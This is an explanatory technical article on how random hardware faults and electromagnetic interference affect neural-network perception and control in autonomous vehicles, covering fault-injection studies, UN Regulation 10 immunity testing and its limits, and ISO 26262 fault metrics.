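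Tracking can also make an error worse. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, describes how a tracker can turn a false object that appears in only some frames into a continuous one. Prediction software then extends the object's path, so the vehicle may predict a collision with a false object at medium range and brake hard. The survey's rules are qualitative and come from work on deliberate attacks, but an accidental error would pass through the same software.

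The braking camera's rule that a pedestrian must appear in several consecutive frames guards against false alarms, but it can let a few missed detections prevent braking. If the rule requires five frames and a fault suppresses the detection in every fifth frame, the longest run is four frames, so the car never brakes even though the detector finds the pedestrian in 80 per cent of frames.

The car's mass limits the effect of brief command errors. If a wrong throttle command adds 3 m/s² of acceleration for one frame, the speed rises by only 0.1 m/s, but if the error lasts two seconds, the speed rises by 6 m/s. Steering has a smaller margin for error. At 15 m/s, a heading error of 2 degrees moves the car sideways by about 2 centimetres in one frame and about a metre in two seconds, which can take it out of its lane. Feng and colleagues argue more generally that physical dynamics can amplify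 a failure before the system corrects it.

### Random faults and the worst moment

Researchers use closed-loop simulation to test whether a car recovers from a wrong output, because tests on stored pictures cannot show this. In the simulation, the driving software steers a simulated car, and the car's new position determines the next picture.

*AVFI*, an early example by Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), connected CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to a neural network that drives using a single front camera, and disturbed the network's input, output and timing. One of the preliminary results resembles the two-second case. At 15 frames a second, a delay of 30 frames between the network's decision and the car's response clearly increased traffic violations. *AVFI* also replaced accuracy with measures of driving, such as violations per kilometre, accidents per kilometre and the time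 from a fault to the first violation.

The same group then used a tool called DriveFI to test two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) reports 2,400 simulated drives with DriveAV, in each of which the team flipped bits in the result of a random graphics-processor instruction. The fault silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command in 1.9 per cent of the drives, and the software crashed or hung in 7.35 per cent. The team counted a drive as hazardous if the vehicle came within 1 metre of an obstacle or left its lane, and none did. Altogether, about 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazard.

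Jha and colleagues offer three explanations. The software recalculates its commands many times a second, so a brief error seldom lasts long enough to affect the car's motion. Sensor fusion and the final controller smooth out sudden changes. In many scenes, nothing is close enough to the car for an error to cause a collision.

They then searched for the exceptions. For every scene in three Apollo drives, a statistical model estimated whether one wrong value would use up the car's safety margin. They call this margin the safety potential:

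δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is how far the car can travel before it would hit something. With the stopping distance used above, δ is 22 metres when the pedestrian appears at 40 metres and −8 metres after two lost seconds. (The team calculates d_stop for the strongest comfortable braking, which gives a longer distance.)

The search selected 561 faults, of which 460 caused a hazard in simulation, mostly a collision with a pedestrian. All 460 occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 scenes. These critical scenes were typically those in which the software had just registered a pedestrian and tracking could not yet make up for a missed detection, or in which the car was beginning to brake. One drive, in which all the other vehicles were in another lane, had no critical scenes.

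The search found 460 hazards and the random injections found none partly because the types of fault differed. Many of the random injections flipped bits in NVIDIA's system, while the search replaced whole outputs of Apollo's software with extreme values, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle. There were 98,400 such possible faults per drive, or 295,200 in all, so at least 0.16 per cent of them were hazardous. At that rate, 5,000 random draws from the same list would have produced about eight hazards.

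The DriveFI study left out lasting errors in the weights, on the assumption that error-correcting codes protect the memory. Recalculating the output for each new frame does not correct such errors, because every frame passes through the same wrong weight. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested them on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. They flipped two bits in its neural network while the simulated car approached another at 35 miles per hour. They chose the bits either at random or by searching for those that most distorted the predicted path, and flipped them either at a random moment or when the car had little room for error.

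| Bits | Moment | Forward collisions (% of runs) | Side collisions (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | random | 0 | 0 |
| random | worst | 0 | 0 |
| searched | random | 21.5 | 59.0 |
| searched | worst | 24.5 | 61.0 |

The choice of bits accounted for nearly all of the difference. Choosing the moment raised the total by only 5 percentage points, although crashes came sooner, after 5.1 seconds on average instead of 6.9. In DriveFI, a single-frame error did harm only in rare scenes, but a wrong weight persists and will still be there when a dangerous scene occurs. The comparison probably understates the effect of timing, because the "random" moments came from a 20-second window in which the car was already moving fast and close to the one ahead.

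Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because common error-correcting memory can repair only one wrong bit per word. However, they describe no rule that keeps both flips in the same word, and such memory would repair them if they fell in separate words. Their results show that two wrong bits can crash a car, but not that this is likely, since random pairs caused no crashes. Estimating how often faults cause harm requires a large enough random campaign, because a search finds the worst cases but gives no rate.

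### When one sensor has to cover for another

Cars with several sensors can compare their readings. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in Apollo, which combines cameras with LiDAR. They modelled 16 camera faults and 8 LiDAR faults. They simulated 100 traffic scenarios with and without each fault, and counted only violations the fault caused. To find violations, they varied each fault's severity and other properties using a search. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

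| Fault | Scenarios with a violation, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Camera tilted | 0.6 |
| Camera overexposed | 28.1 |
| Camera lens broken | 34.2 |
| LiDAR beams lost | 60.8 |
| Electromagnetic interference in the LiDAR | 87.4 |
| LiDAR tilted | 95.0 |

Apollo relies on the LiDAR for the positions of objects, so fusion can correct for a tilted camera but not for a tilted LiDAR. Fusion also helps less when one cause affects both sensors. Strong light, for example, dazzled both and led to significantly more violations. Interference on a shared power supply might have the same effect, but the experiments did not include it.

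A count of 87.4 means that the search could usually find interference that caused a violation, so these counts are not failure probabilities. Tian and colleagues applied a model of interference to LiDAR data instead of using a real field. Violations also included blocking another vehicle and failing to reach the destination. In one case, a colour shift made Apollo mistake a green light for red and stop. Only some of the violations would count as dangerous failures, but the study did not grade them by severity.

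### Errors injected between perception and control

Another approach alters the list of objects that the control software receives, leaving out the sensors and networks. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car that had to find a gap between five vehicles crossing its path at up to 15 m/s. They ran 8,695 crossings without injected errors and 9,661 with them. The errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09, raising the collision rate from 1.3 per cent of crossings to roughly 4 per cent.

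Missing a vehicle was the worst type of error, raising the odds to 5.2 times the baseline. A 0.29-second delay in the data had no significant effect, but a 0.58-second delay tripled the odds. Hiding or inventing the first or second vehicle raised the odds five- or sixfold. Doing the same with the third lowered them to about a quarter of the baseline, which the researchers attributed to the particular traffic in the scenario.

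Here too, averages understate the danger. In the runs with "permanent" errors, a random draw at the start decided whether the error would occur, and on average it occurred in only about 18 per cent of runs. The odds of a collision across the whole group were 3.86 times the baseline. If the runs without an error crashed at the normal rate, about one in five of the runs with an error must have ended in a collision.

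The same arithmetic makes another result doubtful. In this group, the average smallest distance to another vehicle fell by 1.73 metres from a baseline of 8.62 metres. If only 18 per cent of the runs contained an error, the distance in those runs would have had to fall by about 9.5 metres on average, which is more than the whole baseline distance. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision odds look more reliable, because they did not differ significantly from the baseline when errors were rare. All these results come from one junction and a deliberately simple controller.

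The effect of lost frames also depends heavily on the manoeuvre. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran the driving software on a real embedded computer and simulated only the road. With 10 per cent of camera frames dropped, the car completed 94 per cent of its missions when following another vehicle, 89 per cent in sharp turns and 55 per cent when overtaking. A failed mission is not necessarily a crash. The cameras delivered 10 frames a second, so at 15 m/s each lost frame would mean another 1.5 metres travelled without a new image, compared with 0.5 metres at 30 frames a second.

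In the same tests, bit flips did the least harm in perception, more in planning, and the most in control. The planner in this system is a small neural network, so a learned model may be used late in the chain, where the remaining software has less chance to correct its errors.

### Does simulated driving misstate the danger?

Simulated drives could exaggerate the danger, for instance because other road users follow a script instead of getting out of the way. They could also understate it. Yuan and Kurdahi point out that pure simulation misses timing variations and computing faults on the embedded hardware. DriveFI's safety calculation ignores skidding, and none of its six scenarios had a vehicle behind the test car, so unnecessary hard braking could not cause a rear-end collision.

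Tian and colleagues made the most direct check by recreating violations from their simulations with a real car running Apollo. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted or moved the LiDAR, and shone a strong lamp at the sensors. The average share of violations that recurred on the real car ranged from 60 per cent with the partly covered lens to 92 per cent with the lamp. The team used cardboard boxes in place of other road users and did not recreate electromagnetic interference.

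This is good evidence that most of the simulated violations were not artefacts. The team did not repeat the harmless simulated drives with the real car, so the number of dangers the simulation missed is unknown. The reproduction rates also varied between faults, so the simulated counts would not apply directly to the road.

Rankings from simulated fault tests seem more reliable than absolute figures. In FaultGene, a language model writes the fault tests. With a tenth of the frames dropped, the success rate for overtaking was 62 per cent in these tests and 55 per cent in hand-made ones, but overtaking was the most sensitive manoeuvre in both. A carmaker could reasonably use such simulations to decide which faults to deal with first, but not to claim an accident rate per million kilometres.

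### Measures that fit the danger

The most common safety measure is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. For the pedestrian at 40 metres, it is 2.7 seconds, and it falls to 0.7 seconds after a two-second delay. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), falsified position data delayed braking in 4 of 10 simulated runs, and time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5.

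A fixed limit for time to collision can mislead because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 15 m/s, the car in the example can stop if the time to collision is 1.2 seconds. At 30 m/s, it needs 66 metres, or 2.2 seconds. The safety potential δ takes this into account, but it depends on an assumed deceleration, which would have to be lower on a wet road.

A useful measure for a pedestrian detector is how often it misses someone in the car's path until it is too late to stop. This rate can rise sharply with little change in recall. Suppose 2 per cent of the pedestrians in a test set are in the car's path and close to the stopping distance. A fault that makes the detector miss all of them lowers recall by at most 2 percentage points. A fault that makes it miss a tenth of the others, all far away or on the pavement, lowers recall by up to 9.8 points but puts nobody in immediate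 danger.

The duration of errors needs its own measure, such as the longest gap in the detection of each object. Sixty missed frames are only 0.3 per cent of a ten-minute drive, but if they are consecutive, the vehicle travels 30 metres without detecting the object. Testers also have to count false detections that cause hard braking, because measures of missed objects don't include them.

### Drones, robots and medical devices

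Most closed-loop fault injection experiments on learned models involve cars, and comparable experiments on other machines are hard to find. The time limits in the braking example do not apply to those machines.

A drone needs motion data continuously to stay level. The low-level controllers in PX4, a common drone autopilot, run at 400 steps a second, according to the sensor-attack survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues. At that rate, two seconds of wrong data would affect 800 steps. A car can often stop when its software detects a fault, but a drone in the air has to keep flying or land. In their drone experiments, Jang and colleagues disturbed the link to the sensor, not a learned model.

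For robots that work beside people, Feng and colleagues cite ISO/TS 15066, which specifies limits on the force, pressure and energy that a human body can bear. If a robot arm always stays below these limits, its camera could miss a person for two seconds and the resulting contact might not injure them. The same error in a fast, heavy arm could be fatal.

Medical devices can have much longer time limits. Two seconds of lost data would probably not affect an insulin pump that receives a glucose reading every five minutes. But if a single wrong reading caused a model to command a large dose, the pump could not remove the insulin once it was delivered.

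## What electromagnetic immunity tests can and cannot show

Unlike the research experiments described so far, immunity tests are compulsory. In Europe and many countries elsewhere, a carmaker can sell a new type of car only after showing that it keeps working in a strong electromagnetic field. Engineers developed these tests long before cars contained learned models, and the tests mostly check the hardware around the model.

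### How a test works

The main rules for cars are in UN Regulation 10. MLIT's *Regulation No. 10*, an earlier edition published by Japan's transport ministry, defines immunity as the ability to operate "without degradation of performance" under specified disturbances. Its immunity requirements cover functions such as braking, steering, airbags, brake lights, the odometer and the data network that the other functions depend on, but a car can still pass if its radio crackles during the test.

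Engineers test individual parts on a bench under the ISO 11452 standards and complete vehicles under ISO 11451. Bedjiah, Klingler and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology to Validate the Radiated Immunity of Sophisticated Automotive Autonomous Systems*, describe the usual vehicle test, which goes roughly as follows:

1. **Chamber.** The car stands on rollers in a semi-anechoic chamber, a metal room whose walls and ceiling absorb radio waves. The wheels can turn as if the car were driving.
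2. **Source.** An antenna in front of the car transmits with its electric field either vertical or horizontal.
3. **Frequency.** The transmitter steps through a range of frequencies. Under an older edition of Regulation 10, the range was 20 to 2,000 megahertz, according to Interference Technology's *UNECE Regulation 10 Vehicle Radiated Emissions Immunity Testing*.
4. **Level.** At each frequency, the engineers raise the field until something malfunctions or the field reaches its target. Bedjiah's team used a target of 100 volts per metre and steps of 1 decibel, or 12 per cent.
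5. **Modulation.** The field is either steady or varies in strength, as the signals of many real transmitters do.
6. **Dwell time.** The transmitter stays at each frequency long enough for the car to react.
7. **Verdict.** The engineers watch the dashboard and the actuators, using a camera or the car's diagnostic link. If something malfunctions, they look for the weakest field that causes it and for the component responsible.

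In bench tests, engineers can use bulk current injection instead of an antenna. A clamp around a cable induces a current similar to what the wiring would pick up from an electromagnetic field.

The current edition of Regulation 10, the 07 series, took effect in June 2025. According to Applus+ Laboratories' *Key Changes in ECE R.10 Revision 007* (2025), it extends the tests to 6 gigahertz and adds pulses that imitate radar. It also allows manufacturers to test parts in a reverberation chamber, where reflecting walls make the field arrive from many directions. According to the Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the test plan must now include a minimum number of steady driving conditions. Countries can refuse new approvals under older editions only from September 2029, according to Applus+ IDIADA's *New Series 07 of Amendments to UN R10 Regulation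 on Electromagnetic Compatibility* (2025).

Tests in other industries follow the same pattern. In IEC 61000-4-3, the usual radiated test for industrial and household electronics, the frequency rises in steps of 1 per cent and the field's strength varies as a 1-kilohertz sine wave. A sweep from 20 megahertz to 6 gigahertz in these steps covers about 573 frequencies. If the transmitter spends two seconds on each, one sweep takes 19 minutes, and the engineers repeat it for each antenna position and polarisation.

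### Two centuries for one sweep

In *Why do we need new standards for EMI Functional Safety Risks?* (2019), EMC consultant Keith Armstrong and Davy Pissoort, a professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, argue that no amount of immunity testing can prove a digital system safe enough. They start by counting the states a small system can be in.

Their example has four inputs of 8 bits each and 16 on/off switches, which makes 48 bits and 2⁴⁸ (about 2.8 × 10¹⁴) combinations. At 100 nanoseconds per combination, a tester needs 2.8 × 10⁷ seconds, or 326 days, to go through them all. To find out whether a field upsets any of them, the tester has to repeat this at every frequency. The number of 1 per cent steps in one decade of frequency, such as 10 to 100 megahertz, is

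n = ln 10 / ln 1.01 ≈ 231

The sweep therefore takes 231 × 326 days, or about 206 years, with the antenna in a single position. The count covers only the inputs, not what the system holds in memory.

Armstrong and Pissoort then assume that clever methods reduce the number of states tenfold and that each test takes only 1 nanosecond. They write that a simple but complete test plan would still take 5,000 years, but this figure appears to leave out the speed-up from these assumptions. Their plan has four antenna directions, two polarisations and three cables, which gives about 5,800 combinations of set-up and frequency. At 326 days each, these would take roughly 5,200 years, but the two assumptions together make the testing a thousand times faster, so the answer should be about five years. Few manufacturers could wait that long either, but the result depends strongly on the assumed testing speed.

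No such speed-up would help with a learned model that processes images. Armstrong and Pissoort count 2¹⁴⁴ input states for a car computer with 18 cameras, but this allows each camera only one 8-bit number, equivalent to a single pixel. One frame from a camera with a million 8-bit pixels can take 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different values. Nobody could test a pedestrian detector on all of them, even without interference. Developers instead test a sample of images and draw conclusions about the rest, so the counting argument is weak unless this kind of inference is invalid.

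### What a tester can infer about untested states

Armstrong and Pissoort argue that because digital systems are non-linear, a tester who had covered 90 per cent of the states could still predict nothing about the other 10 per cent. This is right about any particular untested state, because a program can handle one input correctly and crash on the next, with no trend in the results to warn the tester.

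If a tester picks states at random, testing some of them provides evidence about the states as a group. If ten states were faulty, a random sample of 90 per cent of the states would miss all ten with a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Much smaller samples are also informative. Suppose a tester exposes a system to the same field in 3,000 randomly chosen driving situations and sees no failures. If one situation in 1,000 led to a failure, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. This calculation does not require the system to be linear.

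But safety targets are far stricter than one in 1,000. In *Managing Risks Due to EMI Needs More Than Immunity Testing*, Armstrong starts from a limit of one death per million people per year and allots a tenth of it to interference, or one in ten million. By the same reasoning as before, showing this through tests alone would take about 30 million device-years without a failure. The result would hold only if the sample matched real use, including the fields and the age of the equipment. So Armstrong and Pissoort's conclusion is right for systems with strict targets, though their premise is too strong.

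Engineers can also draw some conclusions about untested digital states by measuring voltage margins. The number of possible states matters only if interference can flip a bit. On the camera cable described earlier, each bit was a difference of plus or minus 0.2 volts between two wires. If the strongest test field shifts that difference by 0.05 volts, every bit arrives correctly, whatever picture the cable carries. The shift depends mainly on the wiring, the shielding and the direction of the field, which are the same for every picture, so a comfortable margin measured on tested frames is also evidence about untested ones.

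This conclusion becomes less reliable as the margin shrinks, because software can affect the margin. A network that keeps the accelerator busy draws more current, which can lower the supply voltage inside the chip. In the Neural Compute Stick experiments, pulses during inference made the same stick hang or fail more than twice as often with VGG-11 as with either ResNet.

In Armstrong and Pissoort's most striking example, two pieces of equipment passed at up to 100 volts per metre with the standard 1-kilohertz modulation. When the modulation matched the frequency at which the equipment's own circuits worked, they withstood only 0.01 volts per metre. Pissoort and Armstrong add in *Why is the IEEE Developing a Standard on Managing Risks* that both used sensors powered by alternating current. The weakness was therefore probably in an analogue circuit, and it did not depend on the number of digital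 states. A test with more kinds of modulation could have found it, but the engineers discovered both cases by accident.

### Conditions that the chamber leaves out

The differences between conditions in the test chamber and on the road are a more serious problem than the number of states. Armstrong and Pissoort report that immunity standards supposedly cover 80 to 95 per cent of the disturbances that typical equipment meets in a day or week, but they say safety requires at least 99.99 per cent confidence. The two percentages measure different things, since a disturbance outside the standards does not always cause an error, or an error harm. But the standards also leave out rare events, such as lightning, that equipment will probably meet during its life.

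In an anechoic chamber, the field also arrives from one direction, whereas on a street it reflects off buildings and other cars. The new edition of Regulation 10 partly addresses this by letting makers use a reverberation chamber, but only for parts, and they can choose not to. The edition's radar-like pulses also widen the range of modulation tested.

Ageing and combined disturbances are harder to include in tests. A cracked solder joint or a corroded ground connection can weaken a filter. Armstrong and Pissoort cite a filter that became 20 decibels less effective at its maximum rated voltage, current and temperature. That is a factor of ten in voltage, enough to cancel the benefit of testing at ten times the expected field. They estimate that just 50 sets of tests for each of worn parts, unusual disturbances and combinations of the two would mean running the whole programme 150 times.

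Sterniczuk, Zaklika and Kozłowski (2024), in *Identification Tests of Modern Vehicles’ Electromagnetic Environment*, make a similar criticism of the rules for cars. Makers have to test a model only once, before it goes on sale, and nobody heats or shakes the equipment while the field is on. The researchers also measured 43 samples of accessories that people plug into or install in cars, including phone chargers and heating fans, and about 20 per cent failed the emission tests. A car on the road may therefore contain sources of interference that were not present during its approval test. The failures do not show that the accessories would upset a brake computer, because emission limits mainly protect radio reception and lie far below the fields in immunity tests.

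The simplifications help the test methods achieve what Armstrong and Pissoort note are their aims: accuracy, repeatability and low cost. If every laboratory used its own mixture of reflections, worn parts and modulations, a maker could not tell whether a better result came from a new shield or from a change in the test. Testing with a standard field also exposes poor shielding and badly routed cables before they are built into thousands of cars. A pass is good evidence that a new car copes with ordinary radio fields, but it does not show that the car will still do so after ten years or that it can cope with every field it will meet.

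### A car in an empty room

Automated driving functions are also hard to test in a bare chamber. The wheels may turn at 50 km/h while the camera records a motionless wall and the satellite receiver gets no signal. Driving software checks whether its sensor data make sense, so it may disable itself or switch to a preset state, which prevents engineers from testing the function.

Volvo Cars, the Swedish research institute RISE and the company Provinn tackled this by giving the sensors something realistic to detect. electronic.se's *How to Perform EMC Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* describes their project, which used the driver-assistance functions of a 2016 Volvo XC90:

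- **Radar.** The team moved a reflector from side to side in front of the car, like a vehicle entering and leaving the lane. The adaptive cruise control slowed down and sped up as it should.
- **Camera.** A projector on the roof showed a film on a screen above the bonnet. In the film, the car drifted across the lane markings. The lane-keeping system warned the driver and steered back, even with the electromagnetic field on.
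- **Radar and camera together.** Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, needs both sensors. The team used a screen that radar can pass through, and Pilot Assist also steered as expected.
- **Satellite positioning.** An antenna in the chamber transmitted artificial satellite signals, and the navigation system followed the simulated route.

The project showed that engineers can keep such functions active in a chamber. The article does not report field strengths or the number of tests, so it does not show how much interference the car could withstand. The satellite signals were not synchronised with the rollers, so the simulated position did not depend on how far the wheels had turned. A more automated car compares more sensors with each other and would be more likely to detect such a mismatch. The team still had to find ways to stimulate LiDAR and ultrasonic sensors and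 to coordinate all the inputs.

Engineers can avoid the problem by feeding simulated sensor data straight into the car's computer, but they then have to test the sensor separately. In the camera experiments described earlier, interference affected the sensor and the cable, which this method bypasses.

### Test software in place of a scene

Bedjiah and colleagues developed a method that needs no realistic scene. They replace the normal software in each component with simple test programs but leave the hardware and wiring in place, so the driving software is not running and cannot switch itself off. The control computer first sends known data to the diagnostic link, and the engineers check whether the data arrive intact. It then passes on readings from a sensor that receives a known stimulus, and finally sends known commands to an actuator.

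The method assumes that unchanged hardware reacts to a field in the same way whatever software it runs. It also assumes that a test program that activates all the chips, with no filtering that would hide errors, represents the worst case for every other program. Armstrong and Pissoort reject this kind of inference from tested to untested states.

To check the method, Bedjiah and colleagues built a sensor, a control computer and an actuator from small single-board computers. The boards did not malfunction at the test levels, so the team added wire loops to the sensor and the actuator to make them pick up more of the field. They compared the method with a conventional test of the complete system between 200 and 400 megahertz, on a bench and in a vehicle. In the vehicle, the largest difference between the two was 2.3 decibels, just within the measurement uncertainty of 2.38 decibels (a factor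 of 1.3 in field strength).

The frequency bands in the paper agree less well. On the bench, the complete system malfunctioned throughout the range from 294 to 346 megahertz, but the component tests found nothing between 326 and 336. In the vehicle, the complete system malfunctioned from 224 to 270 megahertz, but the component tests found faults only up to 252. The team suggests that the operator, who had to spot errors by eye, missed some between 260 and 266. Small differences in the field could explain other gaps. If a fault appears at 98 volts per metre in one run and would need 102 in the next, a test that stops at 100 records it only in the first run. But in each gap the new component tests missed a fault that the old complete-system test found, and in a safety test a missed fault is more dangerous than a false alarm.

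The experiment is also a weak test of the assumption about software. The added loops fed interference into the boards' power supply and largely determined when the boards failed, so the choice of program was unlikely to make much difference. None of the boards ran a learned model. A neural network uses the memory and arithmetic units much more heavily than a program that repeats known data. The team would have to test one to find out whether this changes the threshold.

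In June 2026, a UN forum adopted a supplement to Regulation 10 that introduces an "Active ADS Mode" (ADS stands for automated driving system) with its own failure criteria, according to the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R10* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the April draft says that automated driving must be running during the test, but that makers may use other methods if it cannot run in the laboratory and the approval authority agrees. A separate proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let makers activate the system with test equipment or modified software. If that fails, they could test it switched off and check for communication errors. GlobalAutoRegs' *Electromagnetic Compatibility* (2026) reports that the working group has postponed the next full edition to 2027 or 2028 so that it can include test modes for automated driving.

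A pass can therefore mean that the car drove correctly through a simulated scene or that its components exchanged test data correctly. In future, it might also mean that a switched-off system reported no communication errors. The difference matters because other regulations use the result. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires that electric and magnetic fields do not impair the system, and it accepts compliance with the 07 series of Regulation 10 as proof of this (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2024)).

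### What a pass means for a perception model

Suppose a car that uses a camera for automatic braking passes an immunity test in which the camera is shown a projected film. Under the usual criterion, this means only that nobody saw a malfunction with one network and a few scenes. If the engineers could show that the field had not changed a single bit in the camera data, the weights or the calculations, the result would apply to any network on the same hardware that did not reduce the electrical margins.

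The choice of scenes affects how many errors a test reveals. The lane markings in a film or the speed signs on a screen are probably easy to recognise, so the correct answer scores well above the alternatives. As the example with the pedestrian and the lamp post showed, a network can tolerate larger errors when this margin is wide. A pedestrian at dusk may score only just above the threshold, and the same interference could make the detector miss the person. A test meant to reveal errors should therefore include difficult scenes as well as clear ones.

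What a test shows also depends on what the engineers record. In the sign-recognition test that Bedjiah and colleagues describe, they watch the speed limit on the dashboard. The display stays the same if interference lowers a detection score but leaves it above the threshold, or if the model misses a single frame and the software carries the last result forward. Watching the display is a reasonable way to judge the whole car, which is supposed to tolerate such errors, but it does not show how close the model came to failing.

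Even a test that records every output could miss a rare error. At 30 frames a second, a dwell time of two seconds gives 60 frames per frequency. If the field spoils one frame in 100, independently of the others, the chance that all 60 are good is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55 per cent. The UN working group discussed a minimum dwell time in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For a learned model, the number of frames and different scenes at each frequency would be more informative than the dwell time in seconds.

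The test could miss a damaged weight. The field might flip a bit that has no effect on the scene in the film, so the car would behave normally, and the computer would overwrite the damaged weight when it reloaded the weights at the next start. Or the damage might become visible only when the film reached a different scene. By then the transmitter would have moved to another frequency, and the engineers would blame the wrong one. Neither the Volvo project nor Bedjiah's method compares the stored weights before and after exposure. This check would take little effort, because a program could calculate a checksum of the weights after each frequency step.

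Applus+ IDIADA reports that the current rules for automated driving require vehicles to stay in a "safe mode" during the immunity test. Stopping safely after detecting interference may be the right response on a road. But if a car stops in the test chamber, engineers can no longer observe its perception model. They learn that the detection worked, but not what the model would have done in a field slightly too weak to detect.

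### Electromagnetic resilience

If tests cannot cover every disturbance, designers can assume that some interference will get through. The traditional approach, which Armstrong calls the "Big Grey Box", instead keeps interference out with shielding and filters strong enough to still work after years of wear. Military equipment often uses this approach, but it is too heavy, large or expensive for many cars and medical implants.

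Electromagnetic resilience means designing a system to detect interference or keep working safely despite it. A British working group published guidance on this in 2013. The engineering association IEEE followed with the standard IEEE 1848-2020 and has been developing a version for machinery since 2023, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *Electromagnetic Compatibility and Functional Safety through IEEE 1848™-2020 and IEEE P1848.1™*. Earlier standards focused more on testing or told designers to consider interference without explaining how.

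Most of the techniques come from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. They include duplicate sensors and data, error-detecting codes, self-tests during operation, and circuits that monitor the supply voltage. IEC 61508 was not written with interference in mind, so designers have to adapt some of the techniques. Duplicate channels, for example, work well if a fault affects only one of them, but a strong field can affect both in the same way.

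Armstrong suggests making the channels different, for instance by inverting one of them. Suppose a computer sends a 0 over two identical lines and interference pushes both up to 1. The receiver gets two matching values and accepts the wrong bit. If the second line carries the inverse, the correct pair is 0 and 1. The same interference turns it into 1 and 1, which is not a valid pair, so the receiver detects the error.

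The system can then correct the data, switch to a backup or enter a safe state. A factory machine can stop, but a ventilator or pacemaker needs enough redundancy to keep operating through the disturbance.

Armstrong would keep immunity tests. A system that detected every error but had poor shielding might be safe, but it would stop so often that its owners would be tempted to disable the protection. In his scheme, ordinary shielding and filters deal with everyday fields, and standard tests confirm this. The resilience techniques handle anything beyond that, including the effects of worn shielding. He also wants equipment to still be able to pass its tests throughout its life, which approving cars only once does not ensure.

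The counting argument also applies to the protective software, since nobody can test all of its states either. Designers therefore combine tests with reviews, calculations and independent assessment. Some techniques also have properties that can be derived mathematically. For example, a good 32-bit checksum misses about one in 4.3 billion random corruptions, whatever the data. Relying on that rate is another inference about untested states, so Armstrong's own remedy contradicts the claim that no such inference is possible.

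The figure assumes random errors, but interference at a single frequency can produce a regular pattern. A European research network on electromagnetic risk has studied how such disturbances defeat one common error-correcting code and how inverting some of the data helps (CORDIS's *Pan-European Training, research and education network on Electromagnetic Risk management*).

Codes and duplicate lines cannot detect interference like the rainbow bands, which altered the pixels before the sensor encoded them. To detect it, a designer needs a second sensor or a direct measurement of the disturbance, such as one from the light-shielded pixels described earlier.

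## How functional safety standards count hardware faults

A car that passes an immunity test can still have flipped bits and worn-out transistors. Functional safety standards therefore limit how often such faults may cause a dangerous failure. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles.

### Random and systematic faults

Both standards separate faults by their cause. A random hardware fault, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit or a transistor wearing out, occurs at an unpredictable time, but engineers can estimate how often it will occur across many copies of a part. A systematic fault comes from a mistake in design, manufacture or operation. If a programmer sets the wrong braking threshold, every car with that software has the fault.

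For random faults, the maker calculates a failure rate and compares it with a target. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, explains that ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for software and instead prescribes methods such as coding guidelines and fault injection. A network's weights resemble software in that every copy has the same flaws. If the network overlooks people in wheelchairs, it does so in every car that uses it. A bit flipped by a particle in one car's copy of the weights, however, is a random fault.

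### From failure rates to a target

Engineers measure failure rates in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. A part with 1,000 FIT fails once in a million hours on average. If a million cars each have this part and run for 400 hours a year, the fleet runs for 400 million hours and the part fails about 400 times a year.

To calculate the rate of dangerous failures, engineers list the ways in which each part can fail. IEC 61508 divides the failures into safe ones, dangerous ones that a safety mechanism detects (with rate λ_DD) and dangerous ones that it does not (λ_DU). The diagnostic coverage is

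DC = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU)

Suppose a chip has 1,000 FIT, but 400 of these are in circuits that the braking function does not use. If safety mechanisms detect 594 of the other 600, the coverage is 99 per cent and 6 FIT remain undetected. Microchip's glossary, *Abbreviations and Definitions*, also counts failures that a mechanism "controls" as covered, so coverage includes wrong bits that a memory repairs.

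ISO 26262 also covers latent faults, which do no harm on their own and go unnoticed. For example, if the circuit that corrects memory errors breaks, the car drives normally until a bit flips and the error goes uncorrected.

The target depends on the hazard. Engineers judge how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in situations where the failure could cause harm, and how easily the driver could prevent that harm. From these they assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. If the system misses a pedestrian, a driver can still brake, so this failure may get a lower level than the system braking suddenly on a motorway. In a driverless car, a missed pedestrian could well be ASIL D.

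| Level | Dangerous failures | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | below 100 FIT | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| ASIL C | below 100 FIT | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| ASIL D | below 10 FIT | at least 99% | at least 90% |

The single-point fault metric is the share of the total failure rate that comes from faults that cannot cause a dangerous failure on their own, because they are harmless or a safety mechanism covers them. The latent-fault metric is the share of those faults, again by failure rate, that do not stay hidden. Without minimum values for these metrics, a maker could meet the FIT limit by using very reliable parts and adding no protection. The minimum values are only recommended for ASIL B, and ASIL A has none.

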